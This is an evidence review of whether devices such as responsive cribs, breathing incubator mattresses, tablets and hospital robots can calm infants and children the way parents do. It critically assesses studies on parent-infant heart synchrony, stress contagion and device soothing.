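Möller and colleagues show that a crib can calm a fussy baby within two minutes, about as well as a parent using the same few techniques. This counts against the idea that a young baby will settle only for a person. They also conclude that the crib "may thus be a co-regulator", but it was not one in the strict sense, because on the fixed setting the baby couldn't influence even the crib's movements. Nor does the study show co-regulation in the functional sense, because it did not test how the babies handled a later upset.

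### What movement and touch do

Movement calms babies even when nothing else changes. *The calming effect of maternal carrying in different mammalian species* (Esposito, Setoh and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which mothers held their babies and alternated between sitting and walking about every 20 seconds. The 12 babies were under six months old. When the mother walked, the baby stopped crying and squirming, and its heart rate dropped quickly. The mother was holding her baby the whole time, so holding alone can't explain the difference.

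Mouse pups react in much the same way when their mother picks them up in her mouth or an experimenter lifts them by the skin of the neck. The response requires the right sensations of touch and movement, but evidently not the mother. Esposito and colleagues think it evolved because a still, quiet infant is easier to carry away from danger. If human babies have a similar reflex, it is not surprising that a crib can trigger it.

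But the calm lasts only as long as the carrying, and a hungry baby may start crying again as soon as the parent stops. Extra carrying through the day reduced crying in a trial with 99 mothers and babies, but two later trials found no such benefit. All three relied on parents' diaries, which did not separate walking with a baby from holding it still. They are therefore a weak test, but they give little reason to think that a baby who gets more rocking learns to need less of it.

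Touch has effects of its own, as the psychologist Harry Harlow showed in the late 1950s. He took newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave them two artificial ones, one of bare wire and the other covered in soft cloth. Even when only the wire figure supplied milk, the monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. When Harlow frightened them with a noisy mechanical toy, they ran to the cloth figure and held on, and after a while they began to explore.

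The cloth figure gave infant monkeys comfort, and even the confidence to explore, without ever responding to them. But monkeys that grew up with only such figures did badly. Many rocked themselves, few mated normally, and some females that became mothers neglected or attacked their young. The monkeys had also grown up without playmates, so the missing mother is only part of the explanation. Harlow's work is therefore a reason not to judge a substitute by how tightly an infant clings to it.

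Human skin, mainly hairy skin, contains nerve fibres called C-tactile afferents that seem suited to affectionate touch. They carry signals slowly and respond most strongly to gentle stroking at about 1 to 10 centimetres a second, the speeds adults tend to rate as most pleasant. Laboratories often stimulate the fibres with a motor-driven brush, so the touch doesn't have to come from a human hand. Neither of Möller's conditions would have stimulated them much, because the babies were in a swaddling sack and nobody was stroking them.

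In 2010, Ruth Feldman and colleagues studied 53 mothers and their babies to test what touch adds when a parent's face and voice are missing. They compared the usual still-face procedure with a version in which the mother kept touching her baby. With touch, the babies' cortisol rose less and their vagal activity was less disrupted. In ordinary play, babies whose mothers tended to stimulate them while the babies were looking away had higher cortisol. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a device could stroke a baby at the perfect speed but at the wrong time.

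### Calmer, a mattress that breathes

Premature babies in intensive care undergo about ten painful procedures a day on average, and their parents can't always be there to comfort them. Holding a baby skin-to-skin is among the best treatments. *Assessment and Management of Pain in Preterm Infants* summarises a Cochrane systematic review of 25 studies covering 2,001 newborns. All 25 favoured skin-to-skin contact, and pooled results showed lower heart rates, less crying and lower pain scores than with standard care. Pavlyshyn, Sarapuk and Saturska (2024), in *The impact of skin-to-skin contact upon stress in preterm infants*, found that cortisol fell in 150 premature babies after such contact, though a before-and-after comparison can't show how much it would have fallen anyway.

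Researchers in Vancouver built a device called Calmer to imitate this contact. It replaces the mattress in an incubator with a platform that has a skin-like cover. The top rises and falls by 10 millimetres, like a breathing chest, and a speaker plays heartbeat sounds at no more than 55 decibels. A nurse measures the mother's resting heart and breathing rates the day before and programs them into the device. Calmer is personal to each baby, but it doesn't respond to what the baby does.

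*Pilot Testing a Robot for Reducing Pain in Hospitalized Preterm Infants* (Williams, MacLean and colleagues, 2019) compared the Calmer robot with facilitated tucking, in which a caregiver's hands gently hold the baby's head and limbs in a curled position. Ten babies had blood taken from the heel, five on Calmer and five with tucking. Williams and colleagues reported 82% more parasympathetic activity in the Calmer group during the heel prick, and 90% more beforehand.

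The main trial did not repeat this result. Holsti, MacLean and colleagues (2019), in *Calmer*, analysed data from 49 premature babies, 22 on Calmer and 27 with tucking. They expected Calmer to do better but found no significant difference in pain behaviour, heart rate or heart rate variability. During the heel prick, the average pain score was 4.0 out of 9 on Calmer and 3.2 with tucking, and heart rate was 180 beats a minute in both groups.

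BC Children's Hospital Research Institute publicised the trial in *Robot an effective pain management tool for premature babies*, quoting Holsti as saying that the robot, Calmer, gave "the same level of pain relief for infants as a human". The trial can't support that claim, because the uncertainty around the difference in pain scores ran from about half a point in Calmer's favour to 2.7 points in favour of tucking, and clinicians regard 2 points as enough to matter. Holsti and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be able to rule out an important difference. Calmer also started 15 minutes before the blood test, while the tucking started only two minutes before.

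Based on an earlier group of similar babies, they estimate that untreated babies would have scored about 6, so both treatments may well have helped. But all the babies in the trial also had a soother to suck, which could account for some of the improvement. Ranger, Albert and colleagues (2021), in *Cerebral hemodynamic response to a therapeutic bed for procedural pain management*, measured brain oxygen in 28 of the babies and again found no difference between Calmer and tucking. With only 12 babies on Calmer, this result shows little beyond the absence of serious problems.

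The most interesting comparison would be between Calmer and a parent's chest, but Holsti and colleagues refuse to make it because, they say, they are not trying to replace parents. They mention an earlier study that compared a similar device with skin-to-skin holding outside any painful procedure. The device did not appear to affect heart rate variability in that study. Their reluctance is understandable, since no one should deny a baby its mother's arms during a painful procedure for the sake of a comparison. But a trial could offer babies both on different days during ordinary rest. Without such a trial, hospitals can't know how much a baby loses when the machine is used in place of a parent.

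Hospitals would have a financial reason to use Calmer. Holsti and colleagues estimate that it could save their 60-bed unit about $380,000 a year in nursing time. Two of the researchers are also co-inventors who could receive royalties, though a public Canadian agency funded the trial. In their commentary *O Parent, Where Art Thou?* (2019), Ullsten, Eriksson and Axelin call Calmer a "substitute parent-device". The inventors insist that parents should always be the first choice, and Ranger and colleagues add that Calmer does not provide all the benefits of parental holding. Whether a busy ward would put parents first depends on staffing as much as on the device.

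### Responsive cribs at home

The crib in Möller's experiment is sold as the SNOO, and at home it normally does respond to the baby. Gluck, Lillis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Longitudinal Infant Sleep Monitoring Using a Sensor-Enabled Responsive Bassinet* that it starts with slow rocking and quiet sound, then steps up through four stronger levels if the baby keeps making noise. When the baby goes quiet, the crib gradually returns to the lowest level. If the crying lasts for about three minutes, the crib switches off and an adult has to take over.

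The crib has some contingent responsiveness, because the timing and strength of its response depend on the baby. But it gives a hungry baby, a cold baby and a lonely baby the same kind of response, which is more rocking and more noise. The three-minute limit is therefore important, because it brings in someone who can find out what is wrong.

Gluck and colleagues analysed the logs of 26,187 babies. At every age up to six months, roughly half of the fussing episodes ended with the crib returning to its lowest level without an adult ending the session. At 8 and 12 weeks, the babies' longest stretch of sleep was about an hour longer than in studies that used parents' diaries. But the study had no control group, and some of the babies would have settled on their own in an ordinary cot. The study also measured fussing by the crib's own movements, so a baby lying quietly awake counted as asleep.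 Families who had given up on the crib dropped out of the data.

The manufacturer, Happiest Baby, owns those data, and two of the five researchers, including Karp, work there. The researchers are fairly open about the limitations and describe the study as a test of the method. Buyers should not treat the figure of one half as a success rate.

In a randomised trial, Quin, Tikotzky and colleagues (2024, *Preventing postpartum insomnia*) recruited 127 first-time mothers in Australia who were sleeping poorly during pregnancy. They gave 44 a responsive crib for the baby's first six months, 42 a course of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, and 41 a booklet about sleep. Compared with the booklet, the therapy reduced the mothers' insomnia over the year after birth, but the crib did not reduce it significantly.

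The mothers with cribs did report sleeping about 41 minutes longer a night at six months, and somewhat fewer symptoms of depression. Quin and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory. The mothers knew which group they were in, they were delighted with the crib, and no device measured their sleep. The babies in the crib group seemed to fall asleep a little faster but otherwise slept much like the others. This was still true at 12 months, when they should have been out of the crib for about half a year. The 12-month comparison is the closest thing here to a test of whether the crib changes what a baby can do without it, and it shows no clear benefit or harm. Two mothers had trouble moving their baby to an ordinary cot.

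Noise is another concern. *Digital health tools to support parents with parent-infant sleep and mental well-being* notes worries about the sound levels of white-noise devices for infants. Möller's experiment played sound at 84 decibels for two minutes, so it doesn't show whether hours of exposure would be safe.

The best argument for a responsive crib may be that it helps the parent. Möller and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a baby's crying exhausts the parent, who then soothes it less well, so it cries more. In extreme cases, constant crying can contribute to depression or to a parent shaking the baby. If a crib gave such a parent another hour of sleep, the parent might be calmer and more patient the next day, and so better able to co-regulate with the baby, even though the crib itself would not be co-regulating.

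A smart crib that settles a baby before anyone gets up changes who responds to the baby. Möller and colleagues are therefore not quite right that it would replace an ordinary crib at night and leave the parent responding to the baby's needs as before. A baby learns partly from crying and having someone come. But parents don't get up for every whimper from an ordinary crib, and a few minutes of rocking at night leave plenty of chances to learn this during the day. Using the crib seems reasonable for an exhausted parent, although the evidence that it gives parents much rest is still limited.

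A larger trial is due to finish in June 2028. *Improving Maternal Mental Health in Military-Affiliated Pregnant Women*, Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registry entry, describes a plan to compare the SNOO with another commercial bassinet among 342 women in the United States. Motion sensors will record mothers' and babies' sleep for a week each month, which should show whether the extra sleep the Australian mothers reported is real. Researchers would also need to film parents and babies together during the day to find out whether rested parents soothe their babies better.

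## Heart rhythms and stress passing between parent and child

The smart crib slowed babies' hearts, but unlike a parent, it had no bodily state for the babies to affect in return. Co-regulation in the strict sense requires influence in both directions, so researchers have to record two bodies at once and look for physiological synchrony to observe it.

Feldman, Magori-Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *Mother and infant coordinate heart rhythms through episodes of interaction synchrony*, recorded the hearts of mothers and their three-month-old babies during face-to-face interaction. They also marked the episodes when mother and baby matched each other in gaze, emotional expression or voice. The two heart rhythms moved together with a delay of less than a second, and the link was stronger when the pair matched in expression or voice. Matching gaze did not strengthen it significantly, according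 to *Concurrent and lagged physiological synchrony during mother–child interaction*.

Feldman and colleagues conclude that, through their faces and voices, people can affect the bodily processes of someone they are attached to. Breathing could also explain some of the result. Laughing and cooing change breathing, which changes heart rhythm, so two people who laugh at the same moment may have similar heart rhythms even if neither is responding to the other's state. Looking at someone has less effect on breathing, which would fit the weaker result for gaze.

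### How unconnected hearts can look connected

To find out whether a mother's heart rate follows her baby's or the reverse, researchers use time-lagged correlation. Suppose they have both heart rates for every minute of an afternoon. They correlate the readings taken at the same minute. Then they shift one record, so that the baby's heart rate at 3:00 is paired with the mother's at 3:01, and calculate the correlation again. They repeat this for longer shifts and in the other direction. If the correlation is highest when the baby's readings are paired with the mother's from one minute later, her heart rate tends to follow the baby's by a minute.

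This doesn't show that the baby caused the change. A doorbell may speed up both hearts, and if the baby's reacts faster, the baby will seem to lead. The same problem arises with stress hormones over longer periods. *Mother infant cortisol levels and maternal childhood adversity* notes that shared environments align the hormone systems of mothers and children, and Bornstein and Esposito add shared genes and culture. Heart rate also tends to drift slowly, so two records can rise together for a while by chance.

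To check whether mothers and babies influence each other's rhythms, researchers often pair each mother's recording with an unrelated baby's. If these false pairs look as synchronised as the real ones, the synchrony probably came from chance or from a laboratory timetable that every family followed. The check can't rule out synchrony caused by something only the real pair heard, such as a doorbell.

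*Proximity and touch are associated with neural but not physiological synchrony* gives some reason to think that shared surroundings do not fully explain the link between mothers' and babies' heart rhythms. Their rhythms were more closely linked when they interacted face to face than when they watched something together, although watching together gave them the same things to react to. Neither how close they sat while watching nor the amount of affectionate touch during play made a difference.

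But synchrony is not easy to find even face to face. Woelflein, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Biobehavioral synchrony between three to four months old infants*, put 94 mothers and babies through the still-face procedure and had usable synchrony data from 57 pairs. They found no sign that the two hearts changed together. But when a baby's heart rate variability (HRV) fell during play, its mother's tended to rise about 10 seconds later. They suggest that the mother's body was compensating for the baby's.

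The average correlation was −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation, and the intervals between heartbeats showed no such pattern. Woelflein and colleagues re-paired mothers and babies just once and did not correct for slow drift. They also averaged the data over 10-second periods, so they could not have detected the split-second coordination that Feldman's team reported.

### Babies whose mothers have just been stressed

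Researchers can avoid the doorbell problem by changing one partner's state and watching the other. Sara Waters, Tessa West and Wendy Berry Mendes did this in *Stress contagion* (2014). They separated 69 mothers from their 12- to 14-month-old babies. Some mothers gave a speech to evaluators who frowned and shook their heads, some gave one to evaluators who smiled and nodded, and others did a similar task without evaluators. The researchers then reunited the pairs and measured how their hearts responded.

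The babies' bodily reactions mirrored their mothers'. This link was strongest when the mothers had faced a frowning audience, and it grew over time. Babies whose mothers had faced evaluators, friendly or not, were also more likely to avoid strangers. The babies had not witnessed the speech, so they must have picked up something from their mothers afterwards, such as a tense voice or a different way of holding them.

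A later experiment, *Mother–infant stress contagion*, also put mothers under stress but found no effect on their babies' cortisol or crying. Both results could be right, because Waters and her colleagues measured activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action within seconds, while cortisol responds slowly. A baby might also become wary without crying. Still, the later result suggests that a parent's stress does not necessarily affect a baby in every measurable way.

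In the same experiment, babies whose mothers cared for them better during the visit had lower cortisol at the end and cried less. This is a correlation, and contented babies are easier to care for, but it is consistent with a stressed parent being able to soothe a child well. Another analysis linked a larger rise in the mother's cortisol to higher cortisol in the baby, but that result depended on how the researchers calculated the rise.

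*Witnessing their mother's acute and prolonged stress affects executive functioning in children* reports that older children's bodies also reacted when their mothers were under acute stress. But the researchers found no evidence that mothers and children shared prolonged stress in everyday life.

### Parents who rise to meet the baby

In *Parents mimic and influence their infant's autonomic state*, Wass, Smith and colleagues (2019) had parents and their babies wear small devices that recorded heart rate, HRV, movement and sound through the day. They used the bodily measures to track each person's arousal, and analysed only the time when both were at home and the baby was awake.

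Over the whole day, parents' and babies' arousal was not significantly linked (p = .15), but when a baby's arousal was among its highest 5% of readings, the parent's rose too. The more strongly the parent reacted, the lower the baby's arousal was afterwards. The parent's response also depended on how aroused they already were. When the baby was highly aroused, parents with low arousal became more aroused, while those with high arousal came down more than they did when the baby's arousal was low. Neither pattern appeared when the researchers re-paired parents with unrelated babies.

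This study comes closest of these to showing co-regulation in the strict sense. The parent partly joins the baby's state and later moves away from it, and the baby settles. However, Wass and colleagues go too far in suggesting that matching the baby's state directly affects the baby. A parent who hears screaming may jump up, cross the room and lift the baby. All of this raises the parent's heart rate, and the experiments with walking mothers showed that carrying by itself calms babies. The parent's arousal might therefore be a sign of effective help without being what calmed the baby.

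### Is more synchrony better?

Many researchers have treated synchrony as a sign of a good relationship, and some evidence supports them. *Mother–child mutually responsive orientation* found that a rise in the mother's respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the fast component of HRV, predicted a rise in the child's shortly afterwards, but only in pairs who were more responsive to each other during play. *Mutual positive engagement with mother* (Abney, Sheinkopf and colleagues, 2026) studied 974 at-risk pairs and found that four-month-olds had higher respiratory sinus arrhythmia while sharing a positive moment with their mothers. This is good evidence that happy exchanges go with a more settled body, but it doesn't show that the mother's heart has to match the child's.

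Smith, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Anxious parents show higher physiological synchrony with their infants*, argue that more synchrony is not always better. They come from the same research group as Wass and appear to have used the same recordings, so their findings are not independent confirmation. They had usable paired data from 74 mothers and their 12-month-olds, and 68 of the mothers completed an anxiety questionnaire. They split the mothers into a more anxious half and a less anxious half.

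Mothers' and babies' arousal moved together through the day when the mother was more anxious (p < .001), but not when she was less anxious (p = .32). Less anxious mothers reacted only to the top 5% of their baby's arousal, while more anxious mothers reacted to peaks in the top 25%. When mother and baby were both highly aroused, less anxious mothers tended to settle, but more anxious mothers did not. Smith and colleagues describe the less anxious mothers as "there when you need me" and the more anxious mothers as "always on".

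Babies of more anxious mothers still had higher arousal 8 to 12 minutes after a negative cry or noise. Across both groups, babies recovered faster if their mothers reacted most strongly only to the largest peaks in arousal, though the correlation was modest (about 0.33). Smith and colleagues suggest that when a mother reacts constantly, her baby has too little time to practise settling alone. This is similar to what one would expect from Tronick's work on mismatches.

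The evidence is suggestive at best, because several of the important results have p-values between .03 and .05, and many mothers in the "more anxious" half had only mild symptoms. Babies who are harder to settle may also make their mothers anxious, and genes could contribute to both.

Woelflein and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis whose results partly conflict with this. Across samples of children from about five months to 17 years old, mothers' and children's HRV had a modest positive link, which was weaker in samples that included mothers with psychological symptoms. The studies varied a great deal. Most of this disagreement may come from treating all synchrony as the same, when a pair can be in step because they are laughing together or because they are both panicking. Woelflein and colleagues describe a newer theory, flexible multimodal synchrony, in which the useful amount of synchrony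 depends on the situation and the people. That seems more plausible than either "more is better" or a single ideal level, though it is harder to test. Nobody has yet shown that moderate coupling in infancy makes children better at managing their feelings years later.

### Two ways to bring a child down

A small invented model makes it easier to see what coupling adds. The numbers do not come from any experiment. Let c be the child's arousal and a the adult's, with 2 as a calm resting level. The child starts at 10 and the adult at 2. At each step, the child moves 0.3 of the way towards the adult. The adult moves 0.2 of the way towards the child and also returns half of the way to rest:

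new c = c + 0.3 × (a − c)

new a = a + 0.2 × (c − a) + 0.5 × (2 − a)

A machine with a fixed target has no state of its own. At each step, it moves the child's state 30% of the way towards that target, which is 2.

| Step | Child with adult | Adult | Child with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

The machine calms the child faster because its target stays at 2, while the child's distress pulls the adult up to 3.6. With a different adult, towards whom the child moved 0.4 of the way instead of 0.3, the child would also be at about 4.7 after three steps. How fast a child calms therefore can't show whether co-regulation in the strict sense has taken place. To find out, researchers have to check whether the partner's state changes when the child's does.

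If the adult and child in the model only matched each other, without the adult's return to rest, they would meet at 5.2 and stay there, both upset. The adult has to be affected by the child and also be able to recover. The less anxious mothers in Smith and colleagues' study are closer to this than the "always on" mothers are.

If the adult instead starts at 8 and the child at 2, stress contagion appears, and the child rises to 3.8 in one step. The fixed-target machine would leave the child at 2, so it has an advantage when the available adult is overwhelmed.

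But a fixed target is useful only if the child needs calming. *Understanding allostasis* (Wass, 2024) describes experiments in which highly aroused one-month-olds preferred to look at less stimulating things, and less aroused ones preferred more stimulating things. A drowsy baby at playtime may need livening up. A designer could let the machine change its target, but the machine would then have to determine the child's state and what the situation required.

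### Sensing, pacing and simulating

Machines can already sense a child's arousal to some extent. One method uses a thermal camera pointed at the nose, which cools when the sympathetic nervous system narrows the blood vessels there. *Neurophysiological markers of asymmetric emotional contagion* describes a study that tracked mothers and children by nose temperature and found that the child's state could lead the mother's.

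In *Multimodal Dialogue Management for Multiparty Interaction with Infants*, Setareh Nasihati Gilani and colleagues (2018) describe a system that used a small robot and an animated signing figure on a screen to engage babies aged 6 to 12 months. The eventual aim was to help babies learn sign language. An eye tracker followed the baby's attention, a thermal camera tracked arousal, and software chose the next action partly from these readings. The eight babies in the test stayed engaged for several minutes. The system shows that a machine can respond to a baby's bodily state, but the researchers were trying to hold the babies' interest rather than soothe them.

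A baby's heart can race from delight or from fear, so Smith and colleagues had people listen to the babies' voices to tell the two apart. A machine that relied on heart rate or temperature alone might try to calm a delighted baby.

Pacing is simpler, since the machine only needs to provide a steady rhythm for the child's body to follow. *Cardiac interaction between mother and infant* describes a study in which mothers breathed at a set pace while their babies lay on them skin to skin. In the first two months, raising the mother's respiratory sinus arrhythmia could raise the baby's, but by three months it no longer did. Calmer, the breathing mattress for premature babies, uses a similar idea, but its main trial did not measure whether the babies' breathing fell into step with the mattress. If only very young babies follow a paced body, a breathing toy for a four-year-old would have to work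 in some other way, such as reminding the child to breathe slowly.

A machine could also simulate a state of its own. The invented model represents the adult as one number and a rule for changing it, and a programmer could give a toy the same rule. The toy's "arousal" would rise when the child screamed, making its heartbeat faster or its voice shakier, and then fall. Purrble, a soft toy with a simulated heartbeat, is one commercial attempt at something like this.

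Someone who thinks a simulated state is enough can point out that a child has no direct access to a parent's feelings either, and responds to the parent's face, voice and touch. If the toy's signals changed with the child's state and helped to steady the child, and the child's behaviour steadied the toy in turn, a researcher recording both would find the pattern that Butler and Randall describe. Parents also don't always feel what they show, and a father who pretends to be calm may still help.

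The opposing view is that Butler and Randall's definition concerns emotional channels, including what a person feels, and a number in a program is not a feeling. The father who pretends is managing a real state, which may show in ways the child learns to read. Steadying him also does him some good, whereas nothing improves for the toy when its number returns to 2, and its maker could reset that number at any time. If any variable that rises and settles were enough, a thermostat connected to a heater would partly meet the definition too.

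The second view is the better reading of the strict definition, at least for devices that nobody has reason to think can feel, but the first is right about what reaches the child in the moment. A simulated state could therefore be useful without being an emotion, particularly if children learn from watching a partner become agitated and recover. Researchers could test this by comparing a toy that simulates agitation and then settles with one that stays calm throughout, and measuring how the children cope with a later upset when neither toy is there.

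## Calming by distraction: tablets for tantrums and robots in hospital

A cartoon can end a tantrum by distracting the child, even though it has no emotional state, real or simulated, and does not sense the child's. Many parents use phones and tablets this way, and some hospitals have tried using robots to distract children while a nurse puts a needle into a vein.

Suppose a three-year-old is screaming because her brother has taken her toy car. Watching him play with it keeps her angry. Her father holds up a phone playing a cartoon, and the bright, moving pictures capture her attention. She stops thinking about the car, and her anger fades. Nobody has told her that she was angry or helped her to ask for the car back, and she may start screaming again when the cartoon ends.

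A child distracted from her anger isn't suppressing it, because a child who suppresses a feeling still has it. Konok, Binet and colleagues (2024) blur this difference in *Cure for tantrums?* when they argue that devices are worrying because suppressed emotions tend to rebound. Their better argument is that a child who gets a phone whenever she is upset has fewer chances to learn other ways of coping, and her parents have fewer chances to teach them.

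Shifting attention is one of those ways of coping. *Parental technoference and preschoolers’ emotional and behavioral problems* describes preschoolers as increasingly shifting their attention on purpose or turning to play. Parents also teach this. A mother in a slow queue might suggest counting red coats, and a few months later the child might start counting without being prompted. A cartoon shifts the child's attention for her, so she may learn to ask for the cartoon instead of shifting her attention herself.

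### A phone for a tantrum

Konok and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of parents used mobile devices to keep their child calm in public. Jenny Radesky, a developmental behavioural paediatrician at the University of Michigan, led one of the first studies to follow such children over time, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2022. Mostafavi reports in *Frequently using digital devices to soothe young children may backfire* that the study followed 422 children aged 3 to 5 for six months, ending just before the pandemic. Parents reported how often they used devices to calm their child and whether the child showed signs of poor emotion regulation, such as sudden mood changes.

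Children whose parents often calmed them with devices became more emotionally reactive. The link was strongest in boys and in children who were already hyperactive, impulsive or quick to react intensely. *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years* adds that in boys and in highly active, impulsive children, more reactivity also predicted more device use.

Konok and colleagues surveyed 265 parents in Nova Scotia, Canada, when their children averaged about three and a half years old, and again a year later. One question was how often they let their child use media "to calm them down when they are upset". About 38% did so regularly or frequently. A year later, their children scored 0.30 points higher than the others on a seven-point scale of anger (p = .013) and 0.18 points lower on effortful control, the ability to concentrate and hold back an impulse (p = .016).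 These gaps are roughly a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. Impulsivity did not differ significantly.

The researchers adjusted for the children's initial scores, total screen time, parenting stress and family background. Earlier anger predicted later anger much more strongly than device calming did, with standardised coefficients of 0.55 and 0.13. If devices do make children angrier, the effect is modest compared with the existing differences between children.

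### Do devices make children angrier, or do angry children get devices?

The link has two obvious explanations. The device may replace practice at handling frustration, so the child falls behind. Or some children may be harder to calm for other reasons, and their parents turn to devices because little else works. Both could be true, and Radesky describes how they might reinforce each other. Quick relief rewards both parent and child, so they use the device more and practise other methods less.

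To compare the explanations, Konok and colleagues used a cross-lagged panel model, in which researchers measure device calming and anger at two points in time. They test whether early device calming predicts later anger among children who started out equally angry, and whether early anger predicts later device calming among families who started out using devices equally often. If only the first prediction holds, it is harder to argue that the children's anger fully explains the link.

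The first prediction held, but the second did not reach significance (p = .094), although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding. The second effect's standardised coefficient was slightly larger (0.16 compared with 0.13) but less precise. The study therefore gives no reason to think that devices affect anger more than anger affects device use.

Even the first result need not be causal, because the adjustment for earlier anger depends on the accuracy of the questionnaire. Suppose a mother underrates her son's temper on the form, but gives him her phone every day because of it. How often she gives him the phone then reflects some of the temper that the anger score missed, so it will help to predict his anger a year later even if the phone has no effect on him.

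The same parents also reported both the device use and the anger. The surveys took place during the pandemic, the first of them during a lockdown. Families who dropped out had used devices to calm their children more often than those who stayed (52% compared with 38%), which could have distorted the result in either direction.

Caroline Fitzpatrick, who also worked on Konok's study, led a further analysis, *Early-Childhood Tablet Use and Outbursts of Anger* (2024), based on three yearly surveys. Its 315 families were also in Nova Scotia and apparently from the same group, so it is not independent confirmation. The three surveys let the researchers compare each child with their own average, which removes the effect of lasting differences between families, such as a generally relaxed attitude to rules.

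When a child of three and a half used a tablet for 1.22 hours a day more than expected, anger was 0.22 standard deviations higher at four and a half. Anger at that age predicted about 17 extra minutes of tablet use a day at five and a half. Fitzpatrick and her colleagues suggest a harmful cycle, but they found each half of it in a different year, and both confidence intervals start just above zero, at 0.01. The comparison also can't account for changes within a family, such as a parent losing a job, that might affect both tablet use and temper. And the researchers measured tablet use in hours, so an hour of drawing counted for more than five minutes of cartoons during a tantrum.

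Larger studies of screens in general point the same way. *Electronic screen use and children's socioemotional problems* (Vasconcellos, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 studies that followed 292,739 children in total. More screen use slightly predicted later difficulties, and difficulties also predicted later screen use, as reported in *Study of 292,000 children finds screen use both predicts and follows emotional struggles* (Dolan, 2025). *Reciprocal Associations between Electronic Media Use and Behavioral Difficulties in Preschoolers* found a similar pattern in 527 German children. Those who used mobile phones more had more conduct problems a year later, and those who had trouble with other children used phones more a year later.

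Michael Noetel, who worked on the large meta-analysis, says in Medical Dialogues' *Screen time and emotional problems in kids* that this is "about as close as we can get to causal evidence" without randomly cutting screen time for thousands of children. He acknowledges that parenting style could still influence both screen time and emotional problems. That is a serious qualification when the effects are small, because even a weak shared cause can produce a small correlation.

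The few studies of devices used to calm children disagree on which children are at risk. Radesky's team found the strongest link in children who already reacted intensely. Konok and colleagues describe a study by Gordon-Hacker and Gueron-Sela that found nearly the opposite, with device calming predicting more negative emotion only in children who had shown little of it before. In another study by Gueron-Sela and colleagues, using devices to manage children's emotions during lockdown did not predict behaviour problems afterwards. The children's ages may explain some of the disagreement, but parents of boys, or of excitable children, cannot conclude much from the subgroup findings yet.

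If displacement is the explanation, screens should do the most harm where they replace the most contact with a parent. *The importance of mother-child interaction on smart device usage and behavior outcomes* offers some support. Toddlers whose screen time rose steeply between ages one and three had more behaviour problems than those whose screen time rose slightly, mainly when mother and child interacted little. But mothers who interact little with their children may differ in other ways.

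The amount of device use should also matter. A child who gets a phone in one upset out of twenty still has nineteen others to practise on. Konok and colleagues couldn't test this because they merged seven possible answers, from "never" to "several times per day", into two groups.

A randomised trial could separate the explanations by taking families who already use devices for tantrums and teaching half of them another method. Total screen time would need to stay the same in both groups. Months later, an observer who didn't know the child's group could watch the child struggle with a frustrating task, with no device in the room.

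The longitudinal evidence makes displacement plausible, but Konok and colleagues go too far in concluding that device calming "hinders development of self-regulatory skills". The case for other methods rests partly on what they can teach. Radesky recommends naming the feeling, or offering something else to do with it, such as hitting a pillow instead of a person. She also suggests jumping on a trampoline, squeezing putty and looking at a jar of glitter, which may distract a child as much as a tablet does. But a child can learn to use the putty or trampoline without an adult, and can stop without a fight, whereas some children have a second tantrum when a parent takes the device away.

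### A robot bear with a person behind it

Hospitals have a different reason to distract children. A child in hospital may be frightened, in pain or bored for hours, and can do very little about it. *Social Robots for Hospitalized Children* (Logan, 2019) describes a trial of Huggable, a robotic teddy bear, with 54 patients aged 3 to 10. Researchers in Boston randomly assigned each child to the robot, an animated version of the bear on a tablet, or an ordinary plush bear that a staff member moved by hand.

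Boston Children's Hospital's *‘Huggable,’ a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress* describes the 30-minute sessions, in which Huggable chatted about what the child liked, told jokes, sang nursery rhymes and played "I Spy". People controlled the robot remotely. A child life specialist, who helps children cope with hospital through play and preparation, supplied its voice, while engineers moved its limbs and eyes. The tablet bear also had a remote operator.

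Of the children who met Huggable, 93% called it fun and 92% wanted to play with it again, compared with 75% and 63% for the plush bear. They also reported happier feelings and talked more joyfully than the children with the plush bear. The tablet bear did about as well as Huggable on fun and wanting to play again, so a robot's body may not have been necessary for much of the appeal. A bracelet that measured skin conductance, temperature and movement as signs of stress showed no significant differences between the groups.

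The results probably make the robot look more comforting than it was, because the researchers left out children who were frightened of it. They excluded five of the 18 children assigned to Huggable because of technical faults, missing bracelet data or fear of the robot. The trial was also mainly a test of whether a hospital could use such a robot at all.

Huggable's comfort depended on a person, as the comfort of a mother's phone call does. In all three groups, an adult listened to the child and decided what the bear should say. Emond, a researcher who was not involved, told the journalist Lisa Rapaport that the trial could not show whether a remotely operated robot was better than a visit in person. Some outcomes improved even with the plush bear. Emond took the results as support for giving children in hospital more company, which is a better reading than that the robot itself eased their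 stress.

### Needles, dancing and empathy

Other trials have used robots during painful procedures. *Socially Assistive Robots for Pain Management and Emotional Responses* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews 13 randomised trials with 619 children. About half of the trials took place before or during invasive procedures. Many used Nao, the small humanoid robot from the zoo storytelling study.

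In a Canadian emergency department, Ali and colleagues compared the robot Nao with standard care in 86 children aged 6 to 11 who needed an intravenous line. Nao introduced itself, guided the children's breathing and danced. Observers saw less distress in the robot group (p = .047), but the children did not report significantly less pain. Lee-Krueger and colleagues had Nao teach breathing exercises before surgery and found no difference in pain or fear among 103 children. Jibb and colleagues split 40 children with cancer into two groups and used Nao with both. It suggested coping strategies such as deep breathing to one group and danced for the other. Neither pain nor distress differed significantly between the groups.

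Trost, Chrysilla and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Assistive Robots Using Empathy to Reduce Pain and Distress*, made the most direct comparison between distraction and something closer to what a good caregiver does. They studied 31 children in Los Angeles, aged 9.6 on average, who were having an intravenous line put in before a scan. All had the usual help from a child life specialist. Ten had no robot, ten played a dress-up game on a tablet with a small robot called IVEY, and 11 met an "empathic" version of IVEY.

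A researcher operated the robot in both versions. The empathic IVEY told the child that its role was to care about them, helped them prepare and practised deep breathing. Its scripted replies changed with how much fear or pain the child reported, which is a simple form of contingent responsiveness.

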